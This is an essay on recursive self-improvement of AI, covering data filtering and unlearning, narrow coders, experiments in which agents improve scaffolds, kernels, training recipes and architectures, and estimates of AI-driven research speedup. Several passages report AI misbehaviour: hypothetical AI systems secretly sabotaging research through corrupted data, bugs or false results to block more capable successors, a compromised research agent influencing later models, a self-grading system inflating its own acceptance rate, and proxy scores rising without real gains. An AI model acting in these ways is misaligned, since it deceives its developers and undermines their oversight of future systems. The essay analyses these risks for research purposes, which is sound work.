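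O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion weights on the data left after filtering. On the harder of two tests of threat-related biology, in which the models couldn't compare a list of possible answers, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their performance in other subjects, common sense and reading did not measurably drop. The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. After 10,000 steps, the filtered models still showed substantial resistance to relearning the material.

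Unlearning tries to suppress a finished model's knowledge of a subject. In circuit breaking, one of the stronger methods, developers train the model so that text on the forbidden subject produces scrambled internal activity while other text is processed as before. This worked about as well as filtering until the model was trained further. Even fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly undid it. The likely reason is that unlearning suppresses knowledge but leaves it in the weights, while a filtered model never acquired it.

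Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information supplied in its prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues gave models trained on filtered data a passage containing the answer, the models answered well. Circuit breaking helped, but an attack that combined fine-tuning with a supplied passage defeated every defence they tried. An agent with a search engine could find many such passages itself.

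### Facts and skills

Biology may be a favourable case for filtering, because a detail about one virus may appear in only a handful of papers. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, and that it fails for tendencies such as rudeness, which a model can pick up almost anywhere. They didn't test practical skills, but by the same reasoning a skill such as debugging should be hard to filter out. Debugging means reproducing a fault, guessing its cause, changing one thing and checking again. People describe doing this in car-repair forums, medical case reports and baking advice, and a filter that removed all such text would leave very little useful training data.

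Developers could still leave code out of the training data. Aryabumi and colleagues trained a model without any code, and it scored zero on programming, so the omission worked at that size. Preventing someone from restoring the skill later would be harder. O'Brien and colleagues expect that a shortage of good data would hold back anyone trying to restore dangerous biology, since the documents and test questions they used had cost over $200,000 to make. Nobody trying to restore programming would face that shortage. Aryabumi and colleagues assembled 139 billion tokens of code from one public collection, over 400 times as much text as the biology attack used.

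A developer who wants a model that can program but can't do AI research would have to filter its training data more selectively. Papers on training neural networks are about as specialised as papers on virology, and a filter could probably find most of them. The resulting model might know nothing about learning rates or network designs, but it could still program and debug, and it could read a machine-learning textbook placed in its prompt. The biology models only had to find an answer in a short passage. Running experiments from a textbook is much harder, so missing knowledge might slow such an agent more than those tests suggest. I still expect filtering to be more likely to delay a capable agent than to stop it.

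### Making a narrow coder

Some of the same difficulties arise when a developer wants to keep coding and drop the rest. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, first examined whether a network can learn a hard skill without also practising easier ones. In each of four easy tasks, the network had to determine whether a particular group of four digits in a string of zeros and ones contained an odd number of ones. In the hard task, it had to do the same for all 16 digits together. A network that has solved the easy tasks can solve the hard one by counting how many of the four groups contain an odd number of ones.

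Michaud and colleagues trained 40 networks on a hard task alone, and none had learned it after two billion examples. When they included easier tasks, 27 of the 40 learned it, typically within 200 million examples. Programming may have a similar structure. To fix a bug from a customer's complaint, a model has to understand the complaint, and it may learn to do that sooner from ordinary English than from code. However, the researchers warn that their task is "fairly contrived" and that plenty of narrow training works, as with self-driving cars, which don't need to be trained on web text.

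A developer can also train a broad model, then make a smaller, specialized one from it. Distillation trains a small student model to imitate a larger teacher's outputs on chosen material, such as Python files. Pruning deletes parts of the large model and retrains what is left. Michaud and colleagues pruned a Llama model with about a billion weights and found, tentatively, that pruning took less data than distillation or training from scratch to reach a given quality on Python.

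The pruning experiment also suggests that Python skill is probably spread across parts of the network that do other work too. The researchers estimated how much each part contributed to Python and deleted the least important parts. After some retraining, the result was no better than deleting parts at random. Careful deletion should have had a clear advantage if Python skill occupied its own region of the network. A better way of choosing what to delete might still find some separation.

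Michaud and colleagues were able to separate skills in networks trained on digits. They continued training on one skill while penalising the network for using many neurons. After pruning, the network kept that skill, and they couldn't recover the other. They tested the pruned Llama models only on Python, so they didn't establish whether anything similar happens in a language model. Those models might still have kept a fair amount of knowledge unrelated to coding.

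### One ability or many?

Michaud and colleagues leave open whether a model's generality comes from many separate circuits or from one algorithm that does everything. A developer could in principle copy out the coding circuits if they are separate, but if there is only one algorithm, it may not be possible to extract a model that is strong at coding and little else.

*A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, an online post about artificial general intelligence (AGI), argues forcefully for the single-algorithm view. Its main example is mathematics, a seemingly safe and narrow domain. Different branches of mathematics deal with objects that behave in very different ways, so a system that can invent a new branch must be able to master unfamiliar ideas of almost any kind, including other people's beliefs and plans. It would therefore have the basic machinery for deception, and nobody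 could remove that machinery without also removing the ability to do original mathematics. The post compares trying to do so to building a system that can drive red cars but not blue ones.

If that is right, original AI research can't be a separate domain either. Fixing the payroll agent's tax rule might be one, since routine repairs may not use the general machinery.

Current models' skills don't look much like a single general ability. The agent that Ivanov and colleagues tested could query a business database but chose "American" suppliers by their names, and some agents that engineer well do research poorly. In the training experiments, training on more code raised some scores and lowered others.

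This unevenness counts against applying the strong view to current models, but it doesn't refute the post that argues for it. *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* treats the language models of its day as large collections of learned routines, and a developer might well be able to remove a few of those. Its claim is about systems that can invent new routines when they need them. Uneven skills can also depend on the same underlying ability. A woman may play chess far better than she writes poetry, but a memory injury would damage both.

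I think a commenter on the post gave the better reply. People once thought that logic, planning, strategic games, language and art each required a core of general intelligence, but engineers managed each without finding one. That record doesn't guarantee that AI research can be managed the same way, but it puts the burden of proof on those who say it can't. The strong view is also hard to use in a rule. The post accepts that outsiders couldn't reliably tell a weak general intelligence from a very large collection of routines, so a regulator wouldn't know when the warning had begun to apply.

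### Why correlated scores prove little

Benchmark results seem to support the single-ability view more firmly. Michaud and colleagues observe that the best systems at coding and mathematics also know a great deal about history, cooking and medicine. Across many models, coding and medical scores would probably rise together, and someone might conclude that they measure the same thing.

Larger models trained on more data tend to improve at everything, so two abilities can improve together even if neither depends on the other. In the same way, children's shoe sizes and vocabularies rise together between the ages of five and fifteen because both depend on age. To find out whether one ability depends on another, a researcher has to hold model size and the amount of training fixed, change one ability, and see whether the other changes.

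In experiments by Aryabumi and colleagues, coding skill and world knowledge looked inseparable when only model size changed, but moved in opposite directions when the share of code in the training data rose. Enlarging one model from 470 million to 2.8 billion weights with the same training recipe raised its world knowledge score 2.7-fold and its coding score 2.5-fold. With the size fixed at 470 million, increasing the share of code from 25% to 100% raised the coding score 2.6-fold, while world knowledge fell to about a seventh of the text-only model's score.

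Part of that fall was inevitable, because when the amount of training text is fixed, more code means less text containing facts. But in the runs where Petty and colleagues added code without removing any English, some knowledge scores still fell as the share of code rose. This may be because small models lack the capacity for both, and a larger model might not have this trade-off.

To show that one ability can be removed cleanly, a developer has to remove it and measure what else is lost. A trade-off between two abilities isn't enough. The model trained without code comes closest to such a test. It scored zero on programming, had the best world knowledge of the six models, and was only about 3% worse at reasoning than the best of them. But it was more than a thousand times smaller than DeepSeek-V3.1, and was never nearly good enough at reasoning to work out programming for itself.

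## How can a coding system improve itself or its successor?

AI systems are software, so an agent that can repair a payroll program can also work on the programs behind a model, if someone gives it access to them. It could change four things, listed here from outermost to innermost.

| Object of the work | Starting material | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaffold | An agent's prompts, tools and control loop | How the agent uses its model | The model's weights |
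| Training code and chips | Programs that do the arithmetic, and chip designs | The speed and cost of training | What the model learns |
| Data and recipe | An existing model, examples and training settings | The weights | The model's basic design |
| Architecture or algorithm | A network design or learning rule | The kind of model that training produces | Possibly nothing |

In all four cases, a model proposes changes, a test scores them, and the system keeps the better versions. *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) states as a law that self-improvement is possible only in domains where someone can check the results. "Law" is too strong a word for such a young field, but the claim fits the experiments below, which all had an automatic score. Most of the doubts about these experiments concern what that score measured.

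### Rewriting the scaffold

The scaffold is the easiest of the four to change, since an agent can edit its own. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) introduced the best-known attempt at this, a system that starts with one coding agent, which edits a copy of its own code. The copy attempts a set of programming problems and goes into an archive. The system then picks another parent from the archive and repeats the cycle. The choice depends on an agent's score and how many descendants it already has, according to *Dalek* (2026), a paper on agent design. The archive lets the search return to an agent that looked mediocre but had, say, a good file editor that later versions could build on.

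*Beyond Superintelligence* reports that a coding agent's score on SWE-bench, a set of real bug reports from open-source projects, rose from 20% to 50%. The underlying model's weights did not change, so the gain came from how the agent used the model. But coding benchmark scores also determined which agents were kept, so the 50% score is weak evidence about any other kind of work.

Later comparisons have been less favourable. Evolving a scaffold takes a lot of computation, which an agent could instead use to think longer or try each problem several times. *Dalek* reports that evolution did not consistently beat these alternatives when both had equal budgets and feedback, and that its gains carried over only to a limited extent to tasks outside the search. The method also needs a good model to begin with. In STOP, an earlier system, a program that improves other programs receives its own code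 as input. Its average performance rose from round to round with GPT-4 but fell with weaker models.

An agent can be good at fixing bugs but bad at producing improved agents. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, described in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), therefore guides its search by how well all of an agent's descendants perform.

In *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026), coding agents wrote programs for simulated robots to do tasks such as hanging up a mug. Sessions that revised the previous program beat sessions that started over in every controlled comparison, on table layouts that were new to all the programs. One task was used to separate the effect of inheriting the program from that of receiving feedback about it, and inheriting the program accounted for most of the advantage. A finished program cost between $4.29 and $8.22, or $55 including the failed attempts.

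Revision raised the success rate on the hardest task, stacking three bowls, by as much as 39 percentage points. But all nine attempts failed the final exam because the robot sometimes broke a safety rule, most often by pushing an object out of the workspace. When given more practice layouts, the agent saw these accidents but still couldn't prevent them.

### Faster training code and chips

Training a model means repeating a few operations, mainly multiplying large tables of numbers, an enormous number of times. A kernel is a small program that performs one of these operations on a chip. A faster kernel lets the developer get the same training result sooner, or do more training on the same budget.

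AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system from 2025, searches for programs of this kind. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes the procedure. A person writes the instructions and supplies a working program and an evaluator, a second program that assigns scores. Language models propose edits, and the system compiles and runs the results. Only correct programs with high scores go back into the pool that supplies the next round. The system also keeps some variety in the pool so that the search doesn't settle too early on one approach.

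Kernels suit this procedure well because the evaluator can compare a new kernel's output with the old one's and time them both. The results are much less open to dispute than a score for "reasoning". *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025) lists matrix-multiplication kernels among AlphaEvolve's uses, along with data-centre scheduling, circuit design and improvements to compiler-generated code. Some of the algorithms AlphaEvolve produces are used in Google's Gemini models, according to *Beyond Superintelligence*. AlphaEvolve uses Gemini models to write its proposals, so these models contribute to Gemini's development, although people choose the kernel and decide whether to adopt the result.

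The gain from any one kernel has a ceiling. Suppose a kernel accounts for a share *s* of training time and becomes *k* times as fast. Training then takes

1 − *s* + *s* ÷ *k*

of the time it took before. If the kernel used 10% of the time and becomes 1.25 times as fast, training takes 98% as long. Even an infinitely fast version would save only 10%, so the system has to keep finding new bottlenecks, and each one it removes makes the remaining parts matter more.

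Any model that performs the same operation on the same kind of chip can use the faster kernel, whatever the model is for. The speed gains carry over less well to other hardware, because a kernel's speed often depends on the details of one chip. The search procedure transfers more easily than the kernels it produces. The encryption engineers used it on calculations with encrypted data, which have nothing to do with training a model.

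Plenty of the code that AI writes inside an AI company has no such effect on training. In April 2026, Anthropic shipped more than 800 fixes to the interface that customers' programs use to access its models. *RSI Is the New AGI* reports that the company's engineers estimated the work would have taken four years without AI. The fixes made the service far more reliable, but that doesn't help train a better model.

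### Training data and recipes

A training recipe specifies which examples a model sees, in what proportions, and with what settings. Changing the recipe changes the model's weights, which a new scaffold or a faster kernel does not do directly.

The most detailed public experiment comes from Amazon. In *A-Evolve-Training*, Shi, He and colleagues (2026) set agents to improve a 30-billion-weight Nemotron model for a logic-puzzle contest run by Nvidia, the model's developer. People first built and checked a working training setup. In each round, eight identical agents started from that setup. One kept it unchanged as a baseline, and the other seven each tried a different kind of change, such as changing the data mix or the training schedule. Another agent read the results and wrote the search policy for the next round, but it could not edit the basic rules people had given it. The experiment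 ran for several weeks on clusters of Nvidia H200 processors, with no human intervention between the initial setup and the final submission.

| Round | Internal score | Public leaderboard score |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written starting recipe | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

The best human entry scored 0.87, and the agents' model ranked eighth of about 4,000. In round 3, training aimed at equation puzzles, the model's weakest area, sharply raised the internal score but barely moved the leaderboard score. The policy for round 4 was therefore to try changes that might lower the internal score while raising the leaderboard score, and this worked.

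Shi and colleagues regard the reversal as discovery because the system changed what it counted as evidence. That is partly fair, since the system detected that the measure it had relied on had become misleading and found a better way to search. But people had already written rules that made the leaderboard authoritative and instructed the system to watch the gap between the two scores.

The same rule weakens the final result, because the system consulted the leaderboard after every round, which made the leaderboard part of the search rather than an independent test. Picking the highest score also tends to overstate the improvement. Suppose that seven new recipes are all exactly as good as the old one, and that chance moves each score by about one point (a standard deviation of 0.01 on this scale). The best of the seven will look about 1.35 points better on average. This effect can't easily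 explain the whole six-point rise, but it could easily explain the last point. Averaging out the luck would mean repeating full training runs, which takes little compute for a tiny model but a great deal for one of this size.

Shi and colleagues ran the campaign once, on one base model and one benchmark. The system also completed the process on Nemotron models with 120 and 550 billion weights, but there were no human results for comparison. The experiment is only loosely self-improvement, because the agents improved a Nemotron model and the design did not put that model in charge of the next round.

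In *EvoMaster* (2026), an agent trained a four-billion-weight Gemma model for GPQA, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science. Its first attempt scored zero on a trial evaluation. The agent then changed the format of the training examples and its rule for choosing among saved versions of the model, and the final version scored 30.13%, with a standard error of 2.17 points. Random guessing among four options gives 25%. The agent did useful work in diagnosing and repairing a failed training run, but the model it produced did only a little better than chance.

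### New architectures and algorithms

A neural network's architecture specifies how its parts connect and what each part calculates. A better architecture could improve every model trained with it, but it is the hardest kind of improvement to verify. A design that performs best among small networks may lose its advantage in large ones, and testing this requires another expensive training run.

ASI-Evolve, built at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, searches for new architectures, better data and better learning algorithms. New Atlas' *Self-improving AI model has people talking* reports a test on attention, the mechanism that lets a language model relate each word to the others. The system's design gained 0.97 points on a standard benchmark, against 0.34 for a human design. That gain is nearly three times larger, not "nearly three times faster" as the article says, and it comes from one test of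 one component. The system also did well on a drug-discovery problem, which suggests that the search method can move between fields. That result doesn't show that the new attention design helps other models.

ASI-Evolve also starts from a store of human research knowledge. Xu Weixian, one of its builders, said that people always propose the initial purpose and core ideas, and that the system explores quickly in the direction they set.

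People stayed just as involved when engineers used AlphaEvolve to design probes for Gemini. A probe is a small classifier that reads a larger model's internal activity, for instance to spot a dangerous request. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that AlphaEvolve closed about half of the gap in test error between a simple probe and the best performance possible. Between runs, the engineers looked at why results on held-out data lagged behind the scores AlphaEvolve was optimising, fixed the setup and started again. This work changed the probes but not Gemini itself, though designing a better safety monitor can draw on much the same skill as designing a better successor.

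No public experiment has gone from improving a component to building a whole successor without people making the main choices. A researcher told Der Spiegel (2026) that a truly self-learning system would need only the instruction to develop a superintelligence, and would break that goal into tasks by itself. With current models, he said, people still decide which part of the code to improve. Sarma and colleagues reached a similar conclusion but warn that research agents inside AI laboratories already have an insider's access to code, data and models. Someone who compromised such an agent could subtly influence later systems long before any agent could design one alone.

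Peter Bentley, a professor of digital biology at University College London, thinks recursive self-improvement would also require a system to enhance its own training and hardware and to test itself exhaustively in the real world. In Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?*, he calls the idea of AIs generating better and better AIs by themselves "nonsense". His conditions are reasonable for a loop with no people in it, but a system that works with people doesn't have to meet them, because people supply whatever it lacks. AlphaEvolve, for example, wrote a faster kernel without having to manufacture chips.

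### A better product or a better improver

An experiment may produce a better agent that is no better at improving agents. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, treat these as separate claims and describe a swap test for whether an agent has become better at improving agents. For the payroll agent, the company would have the January and October versions each try to improve the January version, with the same budget. It would then compare the two resulting agents on payroll jobs that were not used in the improvement work. If the October version produces the better agent, it has become better at improving agents as well as at payroll.

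Few researchers run this test. Chen, Zhu and Zheng examined 90 studies that describe their own systems as recursively self-improving. Only 60% evaluated the final system on tasks not used to select it, and 22% checked the results of two or more complete reruns. Of the 26 studies that claimed a better improvement procedure, 23 made some relevant comparison, but just four compared an earlier and a later procedure from the same starting point with the same resources.

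The audit covers public papers, so companies may have stronger evidence that they haven't published. A system may also have improved even if nobody tested for it. But a rising score is a poor substitute for the test. Chen, Zhu and Zheng mention a system that judged its own answers and accepted more and more of them, while their hidden accuracy stayed the same. In a robotics study, one change after another passed its checks, but the robot never completed the task.

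### Who decides what to improve

The four objects of work describe what changes, but systems can also differ in how many of the decisions they make. *The Last AI Built by Humans*, a paper that researchers at ByteDance, Tsinghua University and other Chinese institutions posted on 10 September 2026, ranks systems on this basis from level 1 to level 5. According to CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve*, a system at level 1 carries out an improvement procedure that engineers designed. At level 2 it begins to choose how to upgrade itself. At higher levels, it determines what new information or experience it needs, and adapts after deployment. At level 5 it keeps refining the methods by which it improves.

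On that description, AlphaEvolve is close to level 1, since a person sets up the procedure and the evaluator for each problem. The agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine are closer to level 2 because they choose their own edits. A-Evolve-Training is harder to place because it has features of two levels. Its agents chose changes to the recipe, as at level 2, but it also rewrote the search policy, which looks like a small piece of level 5, although people had fixed the rules for rewriting it. Kayla Blomquist, an AI researcher at Oxford, told Live Science that the paper describes a gradual handover of responsibility, so there may never be an obvious "last" model built by humans.

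The paper predicts that progress through the levels will differ between fields, with a relatively clear path in software engineering and greater obstacles in robotics and scientific discovery. It also acknowledges that the effort becomes pointless if building and testing each new version costs more than the improvement is worth.

### The payroll agent's last three steps

At step 3, the payroll agent writes a program that loads labelled payslips, trains a small classifier on most of them and counts its errors on the rest. At step 5, it writes a program that does the same with its own work logs and its own model. The second program needs far more memory and computation, but both do the same kind of work, and the agent would probably use standard software for each. The important difference is whether the program may overwrite the classifier's weights or the agent's own.

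Step 4 doesn't require machine learning, because editing a scaffold is the same ordinary programming as step 1, applied to files that control the agent. An agent licensed to repair payroll code and train a payslip classifier is therefore already allowed to use every skill that steps 4 and 5 need.

The checks don't transfer as easily from one object to another. Unlike the classifier's labelled payslips, the logs at step 5 may record a payslip as correct only because nobody complained. A model trained on those logs could learn to make mistakes that employees tend not to notice, and its internal score would rise, much as in Amazon's third round. To catch this, the company would need payslips that an accountant had checked and that nobody had used to choose between versions of the agent.

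The five levels wouldn't identify the step at which the agent leaves its domain. If the company schedules the fine-tuning and writes the procedure, step 5 belongs at level 1. If the agent decides which unusual payslips it needs to learn from, step 5 belongs somewhere in the middle of the scale, but the agent's work may still affect only payslips. A level 1 system that speeds up a widely used kernel could help train models for every other field.

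### Would a system want to improve itself?

People started all the experiments so far because they wanted an improvement. Many people who warn about AI assume that a capable system would seek one unprompted, because greater ability helps with almost any goal. Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, disputes this in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), arguing that a system able to improve itself would usually have good reason not to. He writes of an AI's fears and wants, but notes that readers can take these words as metaphors for how it would act.

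His argument has three steps:

1. A more capable system with different goals threatens a less capable one, whether the less capable one is a person or the AI that built it.
2. An AI can't easily pass on its goals. Imagine a system rewarded for making paper clips, which has come to value bending metal. It trains a successor with the same reward, and the successor discovers that casting clips is quicker and comes to value casting. The successor makes more clips, but from the first system's point of view it is a dangerous failure.
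3. Recognising this danger takes less ability than frontier machine-learning research, and that research is easier than reliably giving a successor the right goals, which is the alignment problem.

If the third step is right, a system would recognise the danger of improving itself before it could do so, and would wait until it had solved alignment. Salib also considers other orders in which these abilities might appear. The worst orders for people seem to be those in which an AI solves alignment early and can improve itself without risk. He argues that alignment would then have to be easy, and people would probably solve it too. Gans (2017) had earlier argued formally, in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, that an AI might restrain itself, but he assumed that an AI could improve only by building specialised AIs. Salib's argument doesn't need that assumption.

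The argument applies unevenly to the four kinds of work. It is strongest when a new recipe or architecture requires training new weights, which may also bring new goals. It is weaker for a scaffold edit that doesn't change the weights. Salib himself considers an AI that only makes its own hardware faster to be taking a relatively limited, low-risk step. A system could be as cautious as he predicts and still rewrite its tools and speed up its code.

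An AI system's reluctance to improve itself wouldn't necessarily be reassuring either. Salib suggests that several reluctant systems might cooperate to stop people from building more capable ones, by corrupting data, adding bugs or producing false results. He sees a possible benefit, since this might prevent a disaster, but the developer would have research agents that secretly sabotage its research.

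The argument's greatest limit is that people can direct AI systems to improve themselves or other systems. Salib excludes narrow systems that lack awareness of their own situation and that people use to improve AI, and he calls attempts to build them "a serious danger". He also accepts that people could push AI to superhuman levels themselves. AlphaEvolve can write a faster kernel without wanting to improve Gemini, and Amazon's agents were training a model other than their own. If the payroll company tells its agent to fine-tune itself every Friday, the agent only needs to follow the instruction.

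## How much does AI speed up AI research?

A faster kernel or a better scaffold speeds up one step of AI research, but the other steps may take as long as before. The best public estimate of the overall effect covers only Anthropic, which seems to have improved its models about twice as fast since October 2025 as before. AI probably accounts for most of the change. The estimate is uncertain, and Anthropic has kept much of the evidence secret. The estimated speedup is far smaller than the twelvefold gain that some of Anthropic's staff report in their own work.

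### When only the coding gets faster

Amdahl's law, which takes its name from the computer designer Gene Amdahl, gives the speed-up of a whole job when only part of it gets faster. Let *p* be the share of the original time that this part took, and *s* the number of times faster it becomes. The whole job then becomes faster by a factor of

*S* = 1 ÷ ((1 − *p*) + *p* ÷ *s*)

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and AI can do 80 days' worth of the work ten times faster. Those 80 days shrink to 8 and the other 20 don't change, so the project takes 28 days, about 3.6 times as fast. Even if AI did its part instantly, the remaining work would take 20 days, so the project can't go more than five times as fast. The same arithmetic limits how much a faster kernel can speed up training.

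The law assumes that the team does the same project as before. In practice, people write more code when it takes less effort to write, which makes the amount of code a poor measure of progress. *RSI Is the New AGI* reports Anthropic's claim that Claude writes 80% of the company's code, up from less than 5% before the preview release of Claude Code. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's figure that the lines of code each engineer merges into the shared codebase per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026.

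An online discussion of an analysis by Kwa shows why the eightfold figure is hard to interpret. Suppose engineers used to spend half their time coding, and every advance needs code and other work in fixed proportions. If coding took no time, they could do twice as much of the other work and would need only twice as much code. An eightfold rise therefore means that AI has sped up the other work too, or that engineers now write code they once would have thought not worth the effort. For example, they might test many more product ideas without finding good ones any more often.

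More code also requires more review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) studied a company during a "2x" mandate, in which AI came to write about 90% of its pull requests (proposed changes to shared code). Pull requests rose to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, but the number of developers reviewing them rose only 1.5-fold. After the mandate, AI-written pull requests took 22% longer from start to finish than the others, adjusting for author, month and size.

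The company kept up by letting more pull requests skip human review. The share reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. Skipping a step is one way to escape Amdahl's limit, because the step then takes no time. An AI company that did the same with its training code would gain speed partly by giving up human checks on the next model.

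### Research tasks

OpenAI has published estimates of how often its agents complete real research tasks without human help, a more direct measure than lines of code. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, the success rate rose between March and October 2026 from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Results varied considerably with the type of work.

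| Work at OpenAI | Agents' estimated success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Writing software that runs and serves models | 25% |

The time an agent saves depends on how long its work takes to check, as well as on its success rate. Suppose a task takes a researcher three hours, and checking the agent's attempt takes half an hour. If the agent succeeds 46% of the time, she checks every attempt and does the other 54% of tasks herself. That averages about 2.1 hours a task, so she works only 1.4 times as fast. OpenAI's agents still struggle with research judgment and planning experiments, and work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a long time to correct.

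The agents are reliable only on much shorter tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, an essay on Ramez Naam's website, uses company data to estimate the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time. After adjusting for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, it estimates about nine minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI. Forecasts extrapolated from benchmarks are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. Part of the gap arises because the benchmark uses times from generally skilled programmers, and an expert may be far faster. The essay estimates that this explains at most a tenfold difference, and attributes the rest to real work being messier than benchmark tasks.

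In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), an academic team gave agents the central question of each of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing, and the papers' authors graded the results. The agents did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on either question. Two papers are a small sample, but the test avoids a weakness of most research benchmarks, which set narrow problems with answers that a program can check.

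In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible, and 82 successive improvements have made training 33 times faster. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that each 1% gain took people about 16 hours, The Decoder reports. Even with a clear score to work towards, contributors spent most of the time they described on ideas that didn't work. METR then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve an already highly optimised version, and they made only small contributions.

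*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares such an agent to a robot that helps pick apples. The robot takes the low-hanging fruit, and people still have to pick the rest. By this analogy, a new agent could produce a burst of improvements and then very few until a better model replaced it. Its record in the first month would then be a poor guide to the following year.

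### A doubling at Anthropic

None of these studies measures how fast the models themselves are improving. METR tried to measure this using data from inside Anthropic. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing and headcount, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic provided its models for free.

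The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. Since October 2025, the index has risen at 1.9 times its earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Bot Mutiny reports METR's guess that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of it. If so, AI alone would have raised progress to about 1.7 times its earlier rate.

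Other reasonable choices in the analysis give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from every developer gives 1.4. METR sees two possible explanations for the gap between 1.4 and 1.9. The index may have scored Anthropic's earlier models too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* favours a third explanation, that Anthropic was partly catching up with the leading developers.

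Newer internal models make it hard to argue that Anthropic made one sudden jump with Claude Mythos and otherwise improved at the old rate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the public models alone could support that explanation. He also reports that in September Anthropic's own document on Claude Opus 5.5 had put the speed-up at 1.5 or more.

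Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, and that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and risked giving other developers a roadmap for going faster. That is a sensible reason to withhold the details, but it leaves the public with a benchmark trend and METR's word that stronger evidence exists.

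Anthropic's staff report much larger gains. Those using the most capable internal model told METR that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. The figure comes from informal Slack polls and interviews. METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its sample size, framing and coarse questions, and had found in previous research that people struggle to give calibrated answers to such surveys. In a METR survey of technical workers elsewhere, respondents reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times (Cunningham et al.).

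A twelvefold gain for researchers and a twofold gain in progress could still both be right. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much faster researchers would have to work to double the rate of progress:

1. Models improve through better algorithms and more training compute, and only the algorithms have sped up. If each had contributed half of earlier progress, algorithms would now have to improve three times as fast to double the total. Cotra allows for two to three times.
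2. Finding better algorithms takes labour and computing for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress rises with the square root of labour, so researchers would have to get through four to nine times as much work.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises the requirement to perhaps ten times.

Cotra finds it striking that this is so close to the staff's own estimate. But the result depends heavily on the second step, so the match is weaker evidence than it looks. If labour counted for a third of algorithmic progress instead of half, researchers would have to work 8 to 27 times as fast, even before the third step.

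### Whether the gains feed back

A doubling of speed might be a one-off gain, or it might help to bring about the next one. Economists study the difference with a model in which *A* is the quality of AI software and *R* is the effort that goes into research. Software quality here means algorithmic efficiency: if *A* doubles, developers need half as much training compute to reach the same level of ability. The rate at which *A* improves is

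d*A*/d*t* = *c* × *R*ᴸ × *A*¹⁻ᵇ

The constant *c* only sets the units. *L* is the return to effort. With *L* = 1, doubling effort doubles progress, and with *L* = 0.5, it multiplies progress by about 1.4. The number *b* describes how quickly ideas get harder to find as software improves. Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate, *c* × *R*ᴸ × *A*⁻ᵇ. When *b* is positive and effort stays the same, growth slows. Cunningham and colleagues point out that industries from agriculture to semiconductors have followed this pattern, needing more and more research to keep growing steadily.

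Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, so that software twice as good provides twice the research effort. *R* is then proportional to *A*, and the growth rate is proportional to *A*ᴸ⁻ᵇ, so it rises with *A* only if *L* is greater than *b*. With *L* = 0.8 and *b* = 0.5, each doubling of software quality makes growth 23% faster, and progress accelerates without more people or chips. With the values swapped, each doubling makes growth 19% slower. Full automation therefore doesn't guarantee an intelligence explosion, contrary to Good's 1965 argument.

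*L* ÷ *b* can be estimated from the history of human research. Growth stays steady when increases in effort exactly offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas. This happens when *L* times the growth rate of effort equals *b* times the growth rate of software quality, so *L* ÷ *b* is the growth rate of software quality divided by the growth rate of effort. Cunningham and colleagues take both to be a tripling every year, which makes the ratio 1, exactly on the borderline.

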